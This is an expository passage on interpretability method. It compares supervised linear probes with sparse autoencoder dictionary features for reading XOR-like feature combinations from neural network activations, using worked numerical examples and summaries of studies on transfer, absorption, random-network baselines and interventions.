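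The improvement might have come from the monkeys expecting the reward, which also follows the XOR. The researchers therefore added a second pair of colours with the same rules and looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. The relevant variable at this point was the context, meaning which of the two rules the colour signalled. Ordinary decoding of context stayed flat over learning, while transfer between the two pairs of colours improved until it matched. Early on, a neuron's preference for one context in the old pair did not predict its preference in the new pair (a correlation of −0.15, not significant), but by the end the correlation was 0.37.

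A similar pattern appears in language models. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' reversal task, with four made-up words in place of images. In some sessions, a model adjusted to a hidden switch after one mistake and answered correctly for words it had not yet seen in the new context. Cross-condition generalization for context across words was 0.85 in those sessions and 0.75 in the others. Ordinary decoding was also higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.79, so the difference was not limited to transfer.

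Zeng and Wang also measured whether the direction for a variable stays parallel when another variable changes. With four conditions, this measure is the cosine between a − c and a + c, which equals the surviving share of the margin in the formula. Without successful inference, the cosine averaged 0.95 for word identity and 0.41 for context. If the formula's assumptions hold, the interaction's variance was about 2% of the variance for word identity and 42% of the variance for context. An interaction that barely affects generalization for one variable can therefore seriously impair it for another.

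### What transfer says about the source of a dichotomy

One possible explanation of the Alice result is that the eight conditions have unrelated activation patterns. To test this, someone could train a probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" on true statements and test it on false ones. The probe would fail if the patterns were unrelated, so success would rule out this explanation and show that the two words interact in a similar way whether or not the statement is true.

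A probe that generalizes would not show why the features interact. In a random layer, XORs of three features usually have less variance than XORs of two. If the three-way XOR has a tenth of the variance of the two-way XOR, a probe for the two-way XOR keeps 82% of its margin when the third feature flips. The probe could therefore generalize whether the XOR is accidental or the model computes it for a purpose.

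A probe's failure to generalize is equally ambiguous. A probe for a faint by-product may fail because other interactions outweigh the by-product, but in the prefrontal recordings a probe for a useful variable also failed. If the researcher measures only accuracy, a change in threshold can make a probe for any variable fail.

Transfer is more informative when compared across dichotomies in the same network. In the digit network of Bernardi and colleagues, all 35 dichotomies could be read from the last hidden layer, but only the two that the network had learned to report transferred better than chance. The training task made those two salient and gave each a coding direction that stayed roughly parallel across conditions.

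Testing whether this geometry affects behaviour requires changing it. Zeng and Wang trained language models to keep the directions for context, response and outcome parallel across conditions, without training them to predict sequences from the task. The share of sessions in which the models inferred the hidden switch rose from 16% to 43%. The training may have changed other things in the models, but this result is more direct evidence that they use the geometry than any probe's accuracy.

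## Sparse dictionary features and supervised probe directions

A linear probe may decode the XOR of "Alice" and "not" from a layer almost perfectly even when a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer has no feature for it. This difference would not show whether the network uses the XOR, because the two methods choose directions by different criteria.

### Reconstruction and separation

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives each dictionary feature an activation fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any one input. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activation vector x. With directions of length 1, the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet minimize the average over inputs of

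‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation and so encourages most features to stay inactive. Some newer designs, such as TopK, have no such penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.

The L1 penalty acts as a threshold. Suppose an input has a component of length h along a dictionary direction that is orthogonal to all the others. An activation of f then contributes (h − f)² + λf to the loss. If h is greater than λ/2, the loss is lowest at f = h − λ/2, where it is (h − λ/2)² lower than with the feature inactive. Otherwise, the best activation is zero.

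A probe's accuracy depends on the gap between the two classes along the probe's direction, relative to the noise in that direction. If both shrink by a factor of a hundred, the probe is as accurate as before, but the direction contributes a ten-thousandth as much to the reconstruction error.

### An XOR with 1% of the variance

Suppose that "Alice" adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, "not" adds another of length 1, and their XOR, when true, adds one of length 0.1. The three directions are orthogonal, and each label is true for half of the inputs. The XOR then has a tenth of the amplitude of a single feature and 1% of its variance. With the rest of the dictionary held fixed, the L1 threshold has these effects on an input where the label is true:

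| λ | Activation for "Alice" | Loss saved | Activation for XOR | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

At λ = 0.2 or above, a dictionary feature for the XOR would never be active. At λ = 0.1, it would reduce the loss, but only by about 1/360 as much as the feature for "Alice", so a dictionary of limited size would achieve a lower loss by using that slot for another feature.

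If noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is added in every direction, the XOR classes, which lie 0.05 on either side of their midpoint, are each 2.5 standard deviations from it, so the best probe is 99.4% accurate. In a layer with 5,120 dimensions, this noise has a total variance of about 2, and the XOR accounts for only 0.1% of the variance of the activations. An autoencoder could therefore explain 99.9% of the variance and still omit the XOR. Real dictionaries leave out much more of the variance. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of it, and Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete.

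An XOR feature reduces the loss even less when the dictionary is trained on ordinary text, where "Alice" and "not" are both rare. Suppose each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. Because XOR = A + B − 2 × AND, the dictionary can tilt its directions for the two words by about six degrees towards the XOR direction. The reconstruction is then right when only one word is present and off by 0.2 when both are. An extra feature could correct this error, but it would be active on only one input in 10,000. At λ = 0.2, it would reduce the loss only about 1/8,000 as much as the feature for "Alice" does. Someone training a probe, by contrast, makes all four combinations of the two words equally common.

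Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data with known features and found that the features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent. The data had 3,200 features of similar strength in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies that varied by a factor of up to 20,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%.

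With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference in a simple readout is about 0.45. This crowding alone does not explain the missed features, because TopK recovered 99.9% of all features from an equally crowded space when they were equally frequent. The other three designs recovered almost none even then, so low frequency is not the only reason dictionaries miss features.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives a general form of the variance argument. Leaving out a direction with variance v adds v to the reconstruction error. For a linear readout refitted after compression, the loss is (v/(v + ρ))², where ρ is the strength of the readout's penalty on large weights. This loss levels off near 1 once v is much larger than ρ. If ρ is 0.001 and the variances are 1 for the single feature and 0.01 for the XOR, omitting the XOR adds a hundredth as much reconstruction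 error as omitting the single feature, but the readout loss is only 17% smaller.

Deshpande's formula applies to compression into fewer directions without a sparsity constraint. In that setting, both criteria drop the direction with the least variance first, so preserving readouts in general does not protect a faint XOR when there are too few directions to keep everything. To keep it, the training has to give that label extra weight. In a synthetic test with sparse autoencoders, Deshpande gave extra weight to a chosen family of faint labels, which reduced the distortion of their readouts by 25%.

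### Feature vectors and readout directions

A dictionary and a probe can give different directions for the same feature, because an autoencoder's decoder estimates the feature vector while a probe's weights are a readout direction. In the earlier example, where A adds (1, 0) and B adds (0.6, 0.8), the readout for A that cancels B is (1, −0.75). It is 37 degrees from A's vector, a cosine similarity of 0.8.

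Garg and colleagues note that this difference bears on whether a sparse autoencoder's encoder or decoder weights give a feature's true direction. Because the two sets of weights serve different functions, it makes sense to compare a probe with the encoder and a difference between class averages with the decoder.

A low cosine similarity between a probe's weights and every decoder direction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the feature. It is better to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations before comparing them with the decoder directions. If A and B vary independently, this turns (1, −0.75) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

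The difference also matters for interventions. Someone trying to insert A might add the probe's weight vector, (1, −0.75). The correct readout for B is (0, 1.25), so this would lower B's value by 0.94, almost erasing B if it was present. Any change in the network's behaviour could then come from the change in B rather than from A.

### Combinations that a dictionary adds or splits

Sparsity can also lead a dictionary to include features for combinations that the network does not compute. Suppose the activations are purely additive, with orthogonal vectors of length 1 for A and B. When both are present, two separate dictionary features need a total activation of 2, while a single feature halfway between the two directions needs only √2 for the same reconstruction. If A and B occur together often enough, this lower total activation makes a dictionary feature for their conjunction worth including.

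A linear probe can then decode the XOR from the dictionary's feature activations, although none could decode it from the original activations. The feature for A is active when A occurs alone, the feature for B when B occurs alone, and the third feature when both occur, so the sum of the A and B feature activations separates the XOR classes. The encoder's nonlinearity creates this separation, which disappears in the reconstruction because the four conditions still form a parallelogram there.

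Shi and colleagues describe a related problem called absorption, in which a general dictionary feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already covers them. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may stay inactive on a particular word that another feature covers. A probe trained on the label "begins with S" does not have this gap. A design called Matryoshka can reduce absorption by requiring smaller parts of the dictionary to also reconstruct the activations by themselves. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, it lowered a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

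### How many dictionary features a probe needs

If a label has its own dictionary feature, a probe that uses only this feature should be accurate. If the label is a sum of many weak signals, accuracy should rise slowly as the probe uses more features. If the dictionary lacks the relevant direction, accuracy should level off below that of a probe on the full activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the largest comparison of this kind. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had been on the front page, and took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each input. For each task, they ranked dictionary features by the difference in average activation between the two classes and trained a probe on the top k. Accuracy rose with k. Dictionaries that allowed more active features per input gave better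 probes, while dictionary size made little difference. These results fit the idea that sparse reconstruction discards information that probes can use.

The researchers then picked the best method for each task using validation data. The dictionary probes were picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average performance on test data. They did not help when training data were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, they often transferred worse than logistic regression on the activations.

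For example, one dictionary feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The feature did not activate on the French phrase.

Another task used sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels, and on those sentences a single dictionary feature agreed with the majority more often than a standard probe did. A dictionary is trained without labels, so it doesn't learn their errors as a probe does, and its features can sometimes be closer to the property that the labels were meant to capture.

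Other researchers had reported that dictionary probes outperform baseline probes. The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the dictionary probes use the maximum activation over all tokens, the probes' share of wins against a last-token baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline could combine tokens too. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that positive and negative studies used different features and classifiers, so pooling over tokens does not explain every difference between them. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

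Sparse probing has to choose features jointly to test XORs fairly. When the four combinations of "Alice" and "not" are equally common, "Alice" is present in half of each XOR class, so its dictionary feature has the same average activation in both. Ranking features by the difference in average activation would therefore put the features for "Alice" and "not" last. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by mutual information between the label and whether the feature is active, but this is also zero for "Alice" and the XOR. That ranking would select a feature for the conjunction, which alone gives an accuracy of only 75%. Combined with the features for "Alice" and "not", it separates the classes perfectly. The test also needs a control for the possibility that the encoder created the conjunction.

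Sparse probing can also succeed with a dictionary that is partly random. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines in which they froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random starting values. The baselines scored about the same as the ordinary autoencoders on sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72), interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the network uses.

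The loosest baseline requires every dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that meets this requirement can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with any target orthogonal to its starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of 0.02.

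### Reconstruction and error

An autoencoder splits every activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, and a researcher can train a separate probe on each. In the worked case with λ = 0.2, a probe on the reconstruction could not exceed 75% accuracy on the XOR, while a probe on the error could decode it. A combination with its own salient direction should remain in the reconstruction.

Autoencoder errors contain information that a linear probe could use. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps to predict the errors from the activations, for many autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps explained 15–72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder. They concluded that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries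 grew. If a dictionary omits an XOR only because the XOR has low variance, the XOR should likewise move from the error into the reconstruction in larger or less sparse dictionaries.

The split has a weakness because the encoder is nonlinear and can create interactions. For example, a TopK autoencoder allows only a few features to be active. When "Alice" and "not" are both present, they may displace a weaker third feature that stays active when only one of them is present. The reconstruction then lacks this third feature exactly when both words occur, so a probe can read their conjunction from the reconstruction and from the error. To check for this, a researcher could subtract the measured interaction term from the activations before passing them through the same autoencoder. If a probe can still read the XOR afterwards, the autoencoder has created the signal.

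A better reconstruction does not guarantee better readouts. Deshpande proved that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal sparsity but preserve different labels. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained an autoencoder with 16,384 dictionary features and added a penalty for lost readouts. The penalty reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6–11.4% in three runs, without increasing reconstruction error.

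The improvement did not extend to every measure. In a similar pair of autoencoders for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five dictionary features did not improve. GPT-2 was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse at choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence when it ran on the new reconstructions. A new probe can decode a label from a reconstruction even if the label is not in a form that the network's later layers can use.

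### Dictionaries for random networks

Marks's scrambled network gave a baseline for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provided a similar baseline for dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then described each sampled dictionary feature and used the description to judge which tokens had activated it.

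In many settings, especially for larger models, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Reconstruction metrics were also similar. The feature scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence.

The two kinds of dictionary did differ in content. In every layer of the random networks, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. This matches Marks's result for the scrambled network, where probes could read the two words but not their XOR. A dictionary feature for the word "Alice" is no evidence of learned computation, since a dictionary for a random network would contain one too. A feature that depends on several distant words would be better evidence. Heap and colleagues stress that their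 result concerns the scores and does not show that dictionaries for trained networks contain nothing more than those for random networks.

### Changing the activations

Only an intervention can show that a network uses a direction. Reversing the component for the XOR of "not" and truth should reverse the model's judgement of the statement. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no obvious predicted effect, so a researcher can only test whether changing its component has a larger effect than an equally large change in a random direction. The change should also stay within the XOR component's natural range, because a much larger one could disturb the network in ways unrelated to the label.

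The theorem of Hänni and colleagues on random layers gives a reason to expect many directions to have no effect, since such a layer makes conjunctions readable whether or not a later layer uses them. Dictionary features can also be unused, because an ordinary autoencoder represents directions with high variance even if the network hardly uses them. In a study by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 dictionary features in a cluster around one such direction, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two. When the researchers replaced the activations along this direction with values from other inputs, the output barely changed, except at the first token.

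Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which parts of a network produce a probe's score. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from its input. For each prompt, they built one graph of the transcoder features that contributed to the probe's score and another for the model's next token. They then removed features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. In Gemma-2-2B, removing these features had the following effects.

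| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features behind much of the probe's score could be removed without any effect on the next token. This suggests that the information is decodable but unused, although the selection of features partly guarantees the result, since a feature is left out of the token's graph if it contributes little to that token. The next token is also a narrow measure of use, because a model can represent toxicity at one point and use it several words later. The features in both graphs mattered for the score and often for the token. For truthfulness, most of the probe's score depended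 on these shared features. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe did not change its score at all.

The graphs could still help with XORs. Palit and colleagues could predict a probe's accuracy for a given concept and layer from the shape of the graph alone, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 when predicting from the layer's depth. In layers where probes were accurate, a few strongly active features accounted for most of the score. All four of their concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) are plausibly useful to a language model. An accidental XOR should instead have an accurate probe but a graph that spreads over many weak contributions.

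### What an absence from the dictionary means

A label may be important to a network even if a dictionary has no feature for it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on a network trained on neutrino detector data predicted how wrong an estimate of a particle's direction would be, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single dictionary feature passed the paper's tests for this property. The error of an estimate is hardly an arbitrary label, and several dictionary features together might still encode it.

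Training data can also cause a gap. Shi and colleagues review work by Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in a sentence. Autoencoders trained on sentences from this task came close to matching a dictionary built from known labels. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse in every causal test, though they had also received less tuning. For the Alice experiment, it would therefore be worth training an autoencoder on the city statements, where all the combinations are common.

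The XOR of "not" and truth, another label in the city statements, can be used to check the dictionary. Judging a statement requires this XOR, so a suitable dictionary should have a feature for it. If the dictionary lacks one, the absence of a feature for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is uninformative. If the dictionary has a feature only for the XOR of "not" and truth, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is at least much fainter, and testing whether the model uses it would require an intervention.
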